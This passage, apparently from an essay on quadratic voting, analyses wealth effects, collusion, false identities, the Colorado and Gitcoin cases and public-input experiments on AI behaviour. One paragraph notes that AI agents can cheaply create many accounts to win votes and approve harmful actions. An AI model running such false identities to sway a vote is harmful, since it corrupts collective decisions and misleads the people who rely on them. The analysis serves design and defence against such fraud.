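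The reduction is large, but a fifth of the voters still have half the votes. The reduction also depends on everyone spending their whole budget, which people don't do when the budget is their savings. Suppose all 100 people care equally and the value of a dollar to each person is inversely proportional to their wealth. Someone with 16 times as much wealth is then willing to pay 16 times as much to win, so by the formula above she buys 16 times as many votes. This costs her 256 times as much as her poorer neighbour spends, but she can afford it as long as votes are cheap compared with her wealth. The 20 richer voters then have 80 per cent of the votes again, because quadratic pricing limits how many votes a given sum can buy but doesn't change how much more a rich person is willing to pay to win.

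Posner and Weyl would also return the revenue in equal shares. In Example A, suppose again that *v* votes cost *v*² cents and each vote seems to add two percentage points to the chance of winning. If money matters four times as much to the 40 as to the 60, each of the 40 pays about 0.56 cents and each of the 60 pays 1 cent. After the refund, each of the 40 has gained about a quarter of a cent overall, but they have lost a constraint for which each would have paid 75 cents. If money mattered only twice as much to the 40, each of them would pay 2.25 cents, and equal refunds would move money from the poorer group to the richer one.

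A broader reply is that rich people already buy influence through campaign contributions and lobbyists. Posner and Weyl argue that paid votes could replace some of this spending and reduce money's overall influence. This is possible, but rich campaigners could buy votes and still keep their lobbyists, and nobody has tested which would happen.

Voters also cannot easily use paid votes to compensate the losers, because quadratic voting adds up dollar gains and losses regardless of who receives the money. Posner and Weyl point out that a dollar is worth a dollar to everyone, so quadratic voting should not lead a majority to seize a minority's property. But suppose the 60 win Example A, and the group then votes on whether the 60 should pay the 40 a total of $30 in compensation. The payment is worth $30 to one side and costs the other $30, so the two sides buy the same number of votes and tie.

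The organisers could charge poorer people less. If *v* votes cost *v*²/*b*, the *b* cancels out, and the constraint passes by 120 to 60 again. If a dollar matters in inverse proportion to wealth, the price would be a percentage of wealth. One vote might cost 0.01 per cent of what a voter owns, and two votes 0.04 per cent. But somebody would have to decide how much a dollar matters to each person, the kind of comparison Robbins thought no observation could settle. They would also have to check people's wealth before they voted, which many people would find offensive whichever group it favoured.

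Some critics object to paid votes even when the results are good, because they think citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence a public decision. A poor woman who bought one vote because she needed the rest of her money for rent could fairly complain about a neighbour who bought three. She would have no complaint if everyone had the same wealth, since she could then have bought three at the same sacrifice. Wealth also affects majority rule through campaigning, but the voting rule itself does not give richer people more votes. The 40 in Example B could fairly answer that an equal vote has never given them an equal opportunity to win anything. This supports looking for a rule that helps permanent minorities without helping the rich, but paid quadratic voting is not such a rule.

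The philosopher Alfred Archer and his co-authors, Bart Engelen and Viktor Ivanković, argue that markets in votes either lead to a "tyranny of wealth" or need so many restrictions that they lose the features that made them attractive. Equal voice credits, which nobody can buy or sell, are a severe restriction, so they are a good test of this claim.

### What equal credits fix and what they give up

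Posner and Weyl changed their proposal in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*. According to an abstract on the Election Law Blog, their original version would have let wealthy people use money to buy votes on a question such as whether to build a public park, while the version in the book gives every voter the same number of credits. Poverty then doesn't limit how many votes the 40 can cast, so they can still win the recordings constraint in Example B.

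Equal credits also keep part of the market's appeal. In their 2017 introduction to a collection of papers on quadratic voting, Posner and Weyl complained that existing procedures limit each person to one vote per question, when people could instead trade influence on questions that matter less to them for influence on questions that matter more. Credits let voters make this trade when there are several questions, but with only one there is nothing to trade, and equal credits give the same result as majority rule. Archer and his co-authors' argument therefore succeeds for Example A but fails for Example B.

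The price of removing wealth is that a voter's intensity on each question now counts only relative to her other concerns. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, give a formula for this. They assume that each extra vote has the same effect on the chance of winning, on every question. If a voter has one credit and values the questions at *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, her votes on the first question are

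*u*₁ / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + …).

With 100 credits, she casts ten times as many.

Suppose two tenants each gain 3 from the recordings constraint and each have 100 credits. One cares about nothing else on the ballot and casts 10 votes for it. The other also gains 3 from each of three further constraints, so she casts 5 votes for each of the four. She has half as much influence over recordings, even though they matter just as much to her. This is a serious disadvantage for someone who relies on an assistant for shopping, phone calls and unlocking the front door, and has a lot to lose from almost every decision about it.

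Matt Prewitt, the president of RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes quadratic voting, took a different view of its effect on single-issue voters. He told The Colorado Sun (2019) that the method "imposes a cost on fanaticism", because someone who uses all their credits on one issue has less say overall. The tenant who cares only about the recordings constraint does cast fewer votes in total, 10 against the other tenant's 20, but has twice the other's influence on that constraint. So whether quadratic voting restrains fanatics depends on whether we count votes across the whole ballot or only on the question they care about.

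Casella and Sanchez describe two conditions under which the side with the larger total value would still win. The first is that the square root in the formula is similar for everyone, perhaps because the ballot covers a great many issues. The second is that we decide to measure each person's welfare on the scale the formula creates. That is a moral choice, as it is in relative utilitarianism.

Equal credits also give power to whoever writes the ballot, who can use up the 40's credits by adding a proposal they fear as well as one they want. Suppose someone adds a proposal to Example B that would leave each of the 40 worse off by 6 units and make no difference to the 60. If each of the 40 has 10 credits and casts votes in proportion to intensity, they spend most of their credits opposing the new proposal and cast only 1.4 votes each for the recordings constraint. The proposal loses by 112 votes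 to 0, but the recordings constraint now fails by 56 to 60. The 40 could save their credits if they were sure that nobody would vote for the proposal, but if they were wrong, each would lose 6 units. Paid votes avoid this problem because the 40 could buy votes against the new proposal without giving up any on recordings.

### Evidence that people express intensity

Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in 2019, when they held 41 seats, according to Ballotpedia's *2019 Colorado legislative session*. Late in that year's session, more than 100 bills costing over $120 million in total were competing for about $40 million, The Colorado Sun reported. In 2018, each House Democrat had cast 15 votes for 15 bills. Representative Chris Hansen, who ran the House Appropriations Committee in 2019, said this had produced "this big blob" of bills with about the same support.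 A member with 15 equal votes could not show that her first choice mattered more to her than her fifteenth.

In 2019 the members instead received 100 credits each and voted anonymously by computer. That was enough for a member to cast five votes for one bill, three for each of four others, two for each of five more and one for each of another 19. A bill on equal pay for women came first with 60 votes, and nobody spent all their credits on a single bill. Hansen said that "we got a better signal with less noise". RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* reports that the vote produced a clearly ordered list and showed how steeply support fell from one bill to the next. Hansen and RadicalxChange both have an interest in the method, since Hansen introduced it and RadicalxChange helped design the process and its software.

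The totals did not measure intensity alone, because a low total could mean that members didn't care about a bill, thought it was safe, or had never looked at it. Proposals to legalise sports betting and to end certain taxpayer refunds were among the most important of the session, but they received fewer votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had realised that these would get their money anyway and saved their credits for bills that needed help. Members also tended to choose bills from their own chamber, and may not have known much about the Senate's.

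Other groups have used the method to rank options. Judges at Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a competition for public projects, had 99 points each. A judge who used 81 points to cast nine votes for one project had enough left for four votes on another. At a congress of the political party Volt Germany in Leipzig, most of those who voted on education spent 4 or 9 credits on it, but a minority spent 25 to 49 credits to cast five to seven votes, a difference that one person, one vote would not have recorded.

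In *Quadratic Voting in the Wild* (2017), David Quarfoot and colleagues randomly assigned people to a survey that used quadratic voting credits or to one that used a Likert scale, on which people rate their agreement with each statement separately. Someone who is annoyed or in a hurry can tick "strongly agree" for every statement on a Likert scale, but credits force her to choose. The study found initial evidence that credits showed more clearly what the most strongly motivated people wanted. This partly answers Kendall and Carey's doubt that polls can measure intensity, although it does not show what those people would do if they lost. Collective Decision Engines, the company that Posner and Weyl founded to sell quadratic voting, designed the survey.

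Casella and Sanchez tested a simpler version in May 2016. They recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that year's state ballot, on bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Each person voted for or against each proposition, then divided 100 points among the four to show how important each was to them. Casella and Sanchez then randomly assigned people to one of two voting methods. In one group, each person added one bonus vote to a proposition of their choice, a form of Casella's storable votes. In the other group, each person chose one of four sets of votes. This second group had 313 people after Casella and Sanchez removed unusable answers.

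| Set of votes | Weight of each vote | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Four blue votes | 1 | 4 |
| Three green votes | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Two yellow votes | 1.5 | 3 |
| One red vote | 2 | 2 |

These weights are close to the number of votes four credits would give. Dividing four credits equally among three propositions gives each 1.15 votes, and dividing them between two gives each 1.41. Voters could therefore use something close to quadratic voting without doing arithmetic. To encourage them to take it seriously, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed.

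People used their votes to express intensity, and after choosing a set of votes, they mostly cast them on the propositions to which they had given the most points. But 40 per cent chose the single red vote, which put everything on one question. According to the theory, that was the best choice for only 24 per cent, given the points they had reported. Among those with a bonus vote, 74 per cent used it on the proposition they had rated most important.

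### Evidence about outcomes

Both methods gave the same results as majority rule on all four propositions. The vote on immigration came closest to changing. In the group that used the coloured votes, the proposition failed by 136 to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 with weighted votes.

A single set of results is weak evidence of how a method performs in general, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 electorates, each made by drawing 313 people at random from the original group, allowing repeats. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the expected result of tossing a coin on every proposition and 100 per cent means the side with more points always wins. They tried four assumptions about how people vote, ranging from their actual choices to the choices they should make in theory. On average, the minority won at least one proposition in 30 per cent of the simulations.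 Quadratic voting scored 98 per cent and majority rule 94 per cent.

That is a small improvement on a rule that already did well, and the difference was not statistically significant. In 31 per cent of the simulations where a minority won something, the group as a whole got less of what it wanted, measured in points, than it would have under majority rule. The figure was 36 per cent when the simulation used people's actual choices. Casella and Sanchez found that quadratic voting did better when everyone also had to cast one ordinary vote on each proposition, because this partly offset the overuse of heavy votes.

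In simulations of voting behaviour that combined the two groups, the average scores were 97 per cent for quadratic voting, 94 per cent for the bonus vote and 89 per cent for majority rule. Under quadratic voting, mistakes fell to 13 per cent of the simulations in which a minority won. With the bonus vote, they rose slightly, from 11 per cent in the separate sample to 14 per cent. A single extra vote, which is much easier to explain, therefore gave most of the benefit of quadratic voting. Under both methods, fewer people lost on most of what mattered to them than under majority rule, which is important for a permanent minority such as the 40 in Example B.

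The experiment was a fairly favourable test. Casella and Sanchez picked propositions that seemed unlikely to produce a landslide and that some people would feel strongly about, and intensity is most likely to change the result of votes like these. Their measure of success also gave everyone the same 100 points. This puts people who care about everything at much the same disadvantage as equal credits do, so the measure could not detect that disadvantage.

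There is no comparable measure of whether decisions improved in Colorado. Party leaders kept the final say in 2019 and funded some bills that had ranked low, including one to overhaul sales tax collection. Hansen said that many of the bills would have received money under any procedure. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead of using quadratic voting, and Senator Rachel Zenzinger, who led that process, thought ranking was a simpler way to get a similar outcome. The two chambers had different members with different priorities, so comparing their lists cannot show which method was better.

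The practice continued and spread to the Senate. Colorado Politics' *Quadratic voting, or how General Assembly Democrats decide what to fund* (2021) reports that every Democratic lawmaker received 100 credits. By March 2023 they were ranking 140 bills, according to KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023). The votes were officially advisory, but a former senator, Kerry Donovan, blamed them for the failure of her bill on wildfire investigations. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) found that bills near the top usually passed more often than bills near the bottom, although a bill creating an "In God We Trust" licence plate passed despite being at the bottom of the list. This pattern is weak evidence that the votes had any effect, since popular bills would tend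 to pass anyway.

A conservative nonprofit sued in Denver District Court over the secrecy of the votes (Denver District Court, 2024). In January 2024, Judge David Goldberg ruled that the anonymous ballots broke the state's open-meetings law (The Colorado Sun, 2024). He allowed Democrats to keep using quadratic voting if they published each member's votes. That April they instead used an optional Google survey, in which members picked a limited number of bills in each of three categories and everyone could see each member's picks.

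Hansen had defended anonymity because it let members vote for what they really wanted without pressure from colleagues. The judge objected that voters could not hold their representatives to account for votes they never saw. Ordinary citizens voting on an AI constraint answer to nobody, so they could keep the secret ballot. Publishing legislators' votes has another drawback, because a member who has promised to support a colleague's bill in return for help with her own can then prove that she kept the deal.

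## Collusion and false identities

A legislator who can prove how she voted can make deals, and quadratic voting makes some deals unusually valuable. If she wants 12 votes on a question, she pays 12², or 144 credits. If three friends help her, each of the four can cast three votes for 9 credits, for a total of 36. In general, one person pays *n*² credits for *n* votes, while *k* people who split the votes equally pay a total of *k* × (*n*/*k*)², or *n*²/*k*. Splitting the votes saves credits because each extra vote a person casts costs more than the one before. Her thirteenth vote would cost 25 credits, but a friend who has cast none can cast a first vote for 1 credit.

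People can take advantage of this in four ways:

- Trading votes: people who care about different questions support each other's.
- Group mobilisation: people who already agree organise to cast more votes than each would alone.
- Buying credits: someone pays other people to spend their credits as she wants.
- False identities: one person controls several accounts.

Vote-trading and mobilisation are ordinary politics, while vote-buying and voting twice are usually crimes. The arithmetic is the same for all of them.

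### Trading votes

Suppose two friends have 100 credits each, and each cares about a different constraint. If each spends all her credits on her own constraint, it gets 10 votes. If both spend 50 credits on each constraint, each constraint gets 2 × √50, or about 14.1 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) derives this gain, a factor of √2, for a grants programme run by the blockchain project Optimism. Voters in that programme could not split their votes among false accounts, but two of them could still collude.

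Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, analysed collusion among voters with equal budgets and several options. Under their strict definition, a group colludes when its total vote for each option stays the same, no member spends more than before, and at least one spends less. Members can then use what they save to vote on other options.

Voters can collude by cancelling opposing votes. In an example from the paper, five people cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an option, for a total of 3 votes at a cost of 157 credits. If one of them casts 2 votes, another casts 1 and the rest cast none, the total is still 3 but the cost is only 5 credits. Voters can also swap votes between options. If one person casts five votes for recordings and one for purchases, and another does the reverse, each spends 26 credits. If each instead moves one vote from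 their preferred option to the other, each spends 20 and the totals do not change. Georgescu and colleagues expect such swaps to be possible in almost every real vote, because people's preferences seldom match exactly.

Some of these deals are harmless. In Example B with 10 credits each, one of the 60 and one of the 40 could agree to stop opposing each other on the question each cares about less. Each would then cast 3.16 votes instead of 3 on the question she cares about more, and the compromise would win by more. But if the parents and tenants from the earlier example made the same agreement, both constraints would pass at the shop owners' expense. For every group of one parent, one tenant and one shop owner, each constraint would get 3.16 votes in favor and 2.24 against.

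A secret ballot makes such deals harder to enforce. If one of the two friends breaks her promise and spends all 100 credits on her own constraint, it gets 17.1 votes and her friend's gets 7.1. Georgescu and colleagues consider secrecy the main protection, provided that voters cannot prove how they voted. They think collusion matters most in small electorates, because each person has a large effect. But people in small electorates are also the most likely to know and trust each other, so they can collude without proof.

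### How many colluders it takes

Under paid quadratic voting, where *v* votes cost *v*² cents, the recordings constraint in Example A passes by 120 votes to 60. No single opponent can profitably reverse this, because she would need 62 votes, which cost $38.44, and winning is worth $1 to her. But eight opponents could agree to buy nine votes each, for 81 cents apiece. If the other 52 opponents still cast one vote each, the constraint would fail by 124 to 120. Each of the eight would gain a dollar for an extra 80 cents, and the 40 supporters would lose $120 between them.

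*The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl 2015) estimates how large such a group would have to be in a big electorate. It uses much the same model as the Lalley–Weyl theorem, but adds a group made up of the most extreme people on one side, who know each other's values and act for their joint benefit. Each member counts the others' gains as well as her own, so a group of *M* people buys *M* times as many votes as its members would separately.

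The next table gives his estimates for an electorate the size of California's, assuming that a few people have very large values and one side is clearly ahead in total value.

| Situation | Colluders needed to do serious harm |
|---|---|
| Nobody expects collusion, and members keep their word | 3 to 7 |
| Nobody expects collusion, but members break the agreement if it pays | Nearly 100 |
| Other voters expect collusion | About 1,000 |

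Weyl admits that the first figure is hardly better than the two people who can defeat the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, and he relies on other deterrents. A member may be tempted to buy fewer votes and let the rest of the group pay, and Weyl would strengthen this temptation by making collusion illegal and rewarding informers. The temptation deters collusion well when the two sides' values balance, but when one side is ahead, members need each other more. If one of the eight in Example A went back to casting a single vote, the opponents would lose by 116 to 120, so she would save 80 cents and lose a dollar.

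The reaction of other voters is a stronger deterrent. People who suspect a conspiracy expect a closer result, so they buy more votes. If each of the 40 bought a fourth vote for 7 cents more, they would have 160 votes. The eight would then need 14 votes each, which would cost each of them $1.96, and they would give up. But the 40 can react only if they suspect a conspiracy, and a group of three to seven people can keep one secret.

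Weyl did not fully prove any of these results. He called the ones about collusion "claims", meaning he was at least 90 per cent confident that he could prove them. He was closer to 75 per cent confident in other results in the paper, which he called "conjectures", and his 2017 version still depended on unproved assumptions about how voters behave. The estimates are also not very reassuring for a group of a hundred users, since Example A needs only eight colluders.

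### Organised groups and vote-buyers

The economist Robin Hanson worried in his blog post *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* that the method would give too much power to people who are good at organising. Under majority rule, a group can make sure that its members vote and know which way to vote, but then it has no more votes to cast. Under quadratic voting, it can also get each member to buy more votes, and a larger group has more reason to do so. Hanson later corrected part of this argument. Members of a group can also gain by trading votes with each other, and under both rules this gain keeps growing as the group does.

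A reader replied that he had it backwards. If *v* votes cost *v*^*x*, then *k* people who split the votes equally together pay 1/*k*^(*x* − 1) of what one person would pay. Four people pay a quarter of the price under a quadratic rule and a sixteenth under a cubic one. As *x* rises, the system approaches majority rule, where a person can gain more influence only through other people's votes.

Recruiting people who would otherwise stay at home or vote the other way is worth a lot under majority rule, so the reader is right about them. But Hanson is right about people who already agree and already vote. Under majority rule, one of the 60 people who vote against the recordings constraint can cast only one vote, while under quadratic voting an organiser can persuade her to buy nine. Weyl thought a small group of extremists could do more damage under quadratic voting, but that its members would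 have more reason to defect and outsiders would have a way to fight back.

Goodman and Porter (2020), in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, answered their own question with an example of vote-buying. A proposal would cost 200 people $1.01 each. One supporter would gain $100 and three others $1 each. If each voter thinks one vote has a 1 in 25 chance of deciding the result, the opponents buy 4.04 votes and the supporters buy 2.06, so the proposal fails, as it should. But the main supporter could divide the $4 she was going to spend equally among all four supporters, and each dollar would buy a full vote. Goodman and Porter put the new total at 4.06, just enough to win. (This is slightly too high, because it adds the small votes the other three would have bought anyway as if they still cost the same. The supporters would really have about 4.00 votes and narrowly lose, but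 with a fifth supporter they would have 4.47 and win.)

Banning people from paying others for their votes would not solve the problem, because rich supporters could still spend money persuading others to buy votes. Organisers can also tell their members that the race is close. If one side thinks its votes are twice as likely to matter, it buys twice as many for each dollar at stake and can defeat a proposal worth nearly twice as much to the other side. Goodman and Porter conclude that quadratic voting is no more likely to be efficient than majority rule.

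That conclusion is stronger than their argument supports, because they also say the result depends on who already has too much influence. They think quadratic voting could improve decisions on gay rights, where a minority with a lot at stake has had too little influence, but worsen decisions where government contractors or other concentrated interests have too much. The 40 in Example A resemble the first group, but the manufacturer, which may be much better organised than its customers, resembles the second. Equal credits would stop it from buying votes directly, but it could still offer users a discount for spending their credits on the outcome it prefers.

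### False accounts

Someone with several accounts gets the advantages of a group without having to persuade or trust anyone. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. The opponent in Example A who needed $38.44 for 62 votes could instead buy one vote with each of 62 accounts, for a total of 62 cents. Weyl estimated that an extreme voter in California would have to pose as one or two dozen people to do real damage if nobody expected fraud, and as hundreds of thousands if people did.

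When voters have equal credits, each false account adds another budget. In Example B, 19 false accounts that spent all their credits against the recordings constraint would cast just over 60 votes, enough to defeat it. Under majority rule, someone who wanted to pass the constraint would need 21 false accounts, so the two rules are about equally vulnerable to them in this example.

Quadratic voting is far more vulnerable to false identities when a voter's budget is her wealth and accounts are nearly free, as in many blockchain organisations where people vote with digital tokens. If each token counts as one vote, a holder gains nothing by splitting tokens among accounts. Some designers have proposed counting the square root of each account's tokens instead, to limit the power of large holders. But *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) explains that dividing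 tokens equally among *n* accounts then multiplies the votes by √*n*. Someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes if she keeps them in one account and 1,000 if she splits them equally among 100.

A fee for each account doesn't fix this. If an account costs *c* tokens to set up and use, a voter gets the most votes by spending another *c* tokens on votes in each account. With a fee of 1 token, the 10,000 tokens pay for 5,000 accounts with one vote each. With a fee of 4, they pay for 1,250 accounts with two votes each, or 2,500 votes. In both cases, someone with twice as many tokens gets twice as many votes, which the square root was supposed to prevent.

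Bennett and colleagues recalculated 50 recent votes in five such organisations. Under a square-root rule, an attacker who split their holdings among false identities would have multiplied their votes by between 1,172 and 4,039. At Uniswap, an exchange for digital currencies, about $75,000 would have been enough to win a vote on $300 million. These attacks are hypothetical. The model covers only rules that derive votes from wealth, so it does not apply when verified people receive equal credits.

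### Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has had to deal with false accounts. It uses quadratic funding, a relative of quadratic voting that adds a subsidy to people's donations. Under the basic formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. One donation of $100 earns no subsidy, but 100 donations of $1 bring the project $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy. Gitcoin has a limited pool for each round, so it scales the subsidies down, and any project that has false donors takes money from the others.

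The inventors of quadratic funding, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, called collusion and fraud its central vulnerabilities in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). Two project owners can exploit the formula without false accounts. If each gives $100 to her own project, each project gets $100, but if each gives $50 to both, each project gets $200 before scaling. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) found that a larger group can profit from this arrangement even when some members don't reciprocate.

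*Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11* (Bernardineli, 2021) estimated that 6.4 per cent of users were fake, with a plausible range of 3.6 to 9.3 per cent. The figures for the next three rounds come from *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (2021), *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 13* (2022) and *GR14 Governance Brief*.

| Round | Users flagged as suspicious | Share of contributions |
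|---|---|---|
| 12 | 27.9% | 21.7% |
| 13 | 11.9% | Not reported |
| 14 | 35.8% | 26.9% |

Some flagged users were genuine, and reviewers missed some false ones. In round 11, the process caught about 83 per cent of the users whom human reviewers judged to be false, and the estimated cost of the fraud was only 0.61 per cent of the funding. According to Gitcoin's *Sybil Analysis*, some false accounts do not try to steer subsidies and instead scatter donations across many projects to look human, in the hope of receiving free tokens later. The figures therefore show that false accounts were common, but not that they often changed which projects got the money. Checking was also expensive, with reviewers carrying out 6,000 evaluations at $4.39 each in round 12.

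### Checking that voters are people

A proof-of-personhood check is meant to ensure that each account belongs to a different person. Users of Gitcoin's version, Gitcoin Passport, link one or more social media accounts and pay some tokens, according to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024). This makes a false identity more expensive, but someone who can run a convincing social media account can still pass.

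AI systems make it easier to vote under false identities. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review of AI agents and blockchains, warns that quadratic voting's weakness to false identities becomes acute when agents can cheaply create accounts. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which one person sets up many seemingly independent agents to win a vote and approve harmful actions. It recommends requiring credentials from people in trusted roles and a deposit from voters, which they lose if they approve something provably malicious. A deposit deters fraud only if somebody can prove the fraud, and poor voters would find it harder to pay.

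If a company asked its users to vote on an AI constraint and gave voice credits to every account, a household with three accounts would have three budgets. A good personhood check would fix this, but a verified person could still sell her credits or let someone else's software decide how to spend them. *Toward Web 4.0* reports numerical examples by Tamai and Kasahara in which a form of quadratic voting limited the influence of large token holders but was more vulnerable to bribery than voting in proportion to tokens.

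### Discounting people who act together

Another repair is based on how people behave instead of who they are. When two donors give *a* and *b* to the same project, quadratic funding adds a subsidy of 2√(*ab*), and the project's total subsidy is the sum of these amounts over every pair of its donors. In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed reducing a pair's subsidy the more they support the same projects. He multiplies it by *M*/(*M* + *T*), where *T* is the sum of the pair's √(*ab*) over all projects and the organisers choose *M*.

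Suppose *M* is $100. If two people each give $25 to one project, *T* is 25, and they attract 80 per cent of the usual $50. If they each give $25 to the same 12 projects, *T* is 300, and they attract a quarter of the usual amount, or $12.50 per project. Together they can never attract more than 2*M*, or $200. But this limit applies to each pair, and 50 false accounts form 1,225 pairs, so organisers still need to check identities. Gitcoin used the discount for the official results of its seventh round.

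Gitcoin later adopted a rule that gives less weight to support from people who are already connected. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, report that 89 per cent of Gitcoin's funding rounds have used this rule since it was introduced, and that it has distributed more than $4 million. They interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds, and six complained that the original formula favoured popular projects too much. Some called it a "popularity contest". The interviewees were independent of Gitcoin, but Miller, Weyl and Kanich designed the new rule.

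Miller and colleagues also explain why people can distort the result without colluding. Suppose two people benefit from one project and one person benefits equally from another. If the third person has enough friends who donate for his sake, his project takes almost the whole pool. The friends have made no secret agreement and may simply be kind, but they behave much like Weyl's colluding group because they count his benefit as their own.

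For this reason, the discount also penalises real communities. Neighbours who use the same park, school and library will support the same projects, so their votes resemble those of one person with many accounts. Suppose the 40 in Example B are tenants of one building who agree about most rules for AI systems, and the 60 are strangers who happen to agree on these two questions. If the organisers discount the tenants' votes by more than half and leave the strangers' votes alone, the recordings constraint fails, although nobody has colluded. A permanent minority is especially likely to look coordinated, because its members vote the same way on everything. Someone with false accounts can scatter a few votes to make the accounts look unrelated, but honest neighbours have no reason to do this. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl recognised this tension between building communities and deterring collusion,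 and thought it might be the greatest challenge for quadratic funding.

### The same threats under majority rule and bargaining

Majority rule is also vulnerable to coalitions. Any 51 of the 100 people can decide every question if they vote together, and the other 49 cannot respond by buying more votes. In Example B, the 60 do this without organising. But majority rule has the clear advantage that nobody can gain by spreading her vote among other people. To get more influence she needs more accounts or supporters, each of which adds exactly one vote.

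False identities help under only some bargaining rules. Under the Nash solution, adding 20 false accounts to the side of the 40 in Example A would raise the strictness of the recordings constraint from 0.4 to 0.5. They would not change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which does not depend on how many people are on each side. Forming a bloc can weaken a group's position under the Nash solution. If an arbitrator treated the 40 as a single party but still counted the 60 separately, the strictness would fall to about 0.02.

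Bargaining also gives a hold-out more power than either voting rule does. Suppose the 100 people bargain with payments, and everyone gets nothing if they fail to agree, as in the first bargaining calculations. The full constraint is then worth $120 more in total than no agreement, and anyone can refuse to sign until the others hand over most of that. A hold-out doesn't need false accounts to do this, because each person already has a veto.

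## Experiments that let people express intensity about AI behaviour, 2023 to 2026

Legislators in Colorado and donors on Gitcoin used the strength of people's preferences to divide money. Since 2023, researchers have asked the public how AI systems should behave. One of the first of these projects, Collective Constitutional AI, recorded which side people were on but not how strongly they felt, which makes it a useful contrast with the later ones.

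### Votes that recorded only direction

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles for choosing between possible responses. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had members of the public write one instead. A sample of 1,002 US adults voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own statements after 30 votes. The votes did not record how strongly people agreed or disagreed.

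Huang and colleagues selected statements by a stricter rule than majority support, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", in which the principles that most participants chose would govern. Polis, the software that ran the vote, sorted people into two groups by how they had voted, with about 65 per cent in one and 35 per cent in the other. For each statement, Huang and colleagues multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other that agreed. They kept the statements with the highest products until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at a product of 0.723.

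A statement therefore needed the support of at least 72.3 per cent of each group. If everyone in the larger group but only half of the smaller group agreed with a statement, about 82 per cent of all participants supported it, but its score was 0.5 and it was excluded. The rule multiplies support across groups much as the Nash solution multiplies gains across people, so strong opposition from either group is enough to exclude a statement.

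This protects a minority from principles it dislikes, but it doesn't help a minority that wants a principle adopted. If the 60 and the 40 in Example A were the two groups, the recordings constraint and a principle allowing the assistant to pass recordings on would each score 0 × 1 = 0. The constitution would not mention recordings, and the manufacturer could do as it liked. In Example B, neither constraint would be adopted, and the 40 would get nothing, as under majority rule, even if they cared a hundred times as much.

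The protection also covers only minorities that the software identifies as a group, so it would not help ten domestic workers scattered among a thousand voters. Even when the software identifies a smaller group, a statement could pass with more than a quarter of that group against it if everyone in the larger group supported it.

Most statements were not very divisive, with a median gap of 75 percentage points between the shares who agreed and disagreed. When nearly everyone agrees with a principle, knowing how much they care seldom changes whether to adopt it, but it matters more when two popular principles conflict. Huang and colleagues selected each principle independently and left the model to resolve any conflicts. A user with a disability might care far more about accessible answers than about friendly ones, but the votes did not measure this. They also mention keeping every statement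 and giving the more widely accepted ones more weight in training, but those weights would reflect how many people agreed rather than how strongly.

The resulting model did about as well as one trained on Anthropic's constitution in tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. These results suggest that public input need not make a model less capable. They don't show that the model followed the public's principles, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure this.

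### Voting with tokens on a political video

Inclusive.AI, a platform developed with a grant from OpenAI, let people put different amounts of weight on different options. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, used it to ask 114 people in the United States how a model should interpret political videos. Participants read GPT-4's account of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with an AI system and then with each other, and voted on four options:

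- keep the current model
- provide more specific facts
- add a way for users to give feedback
- analyse the speakers' emotions and sentiment.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four arms. Two arms used quadratic voting, in which casting two votes took four tokens. The other two used weighted voting, in which each token counted as one vote and people could divide their tokens as they wished. Under each method, one arm gave everyone the same number of tokens and the other gave 20 per cent of participants 80 per cent of the tokens, the same split as in Posner and Weyl's earlier example. The next table shows the average share of tokens that participants put on each option and their average satisfaction with the process on a scale from 1 to 5.

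| Arm | Current model | More facts | User feedback | Emotions | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 8.1% | 43.0% | 15.2% | 26.0% | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 11.9% | 32.7% | 21.9% | 30.8% | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 11.9% | 39.4% | 19.0% | 29.3% | 3.96 |
| Weighted, unequal tokens | 14.0% | 40.4% | 18.8% | 24.2% | 3.93 |

(The published averages do not quite add up to 100 per cent in any arm.)

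According to the abstract, voting methods significantly influenced outcomes, but the options ranked in the same order in all four arms: more facts, emotions, user feedback and the current model. The largest difference between two arms is about 10 percentage points, for more specific facts. With about 30 people in each arm and answers this varied, chance alone would produce a difference that large between two given arms roughly one time in six.

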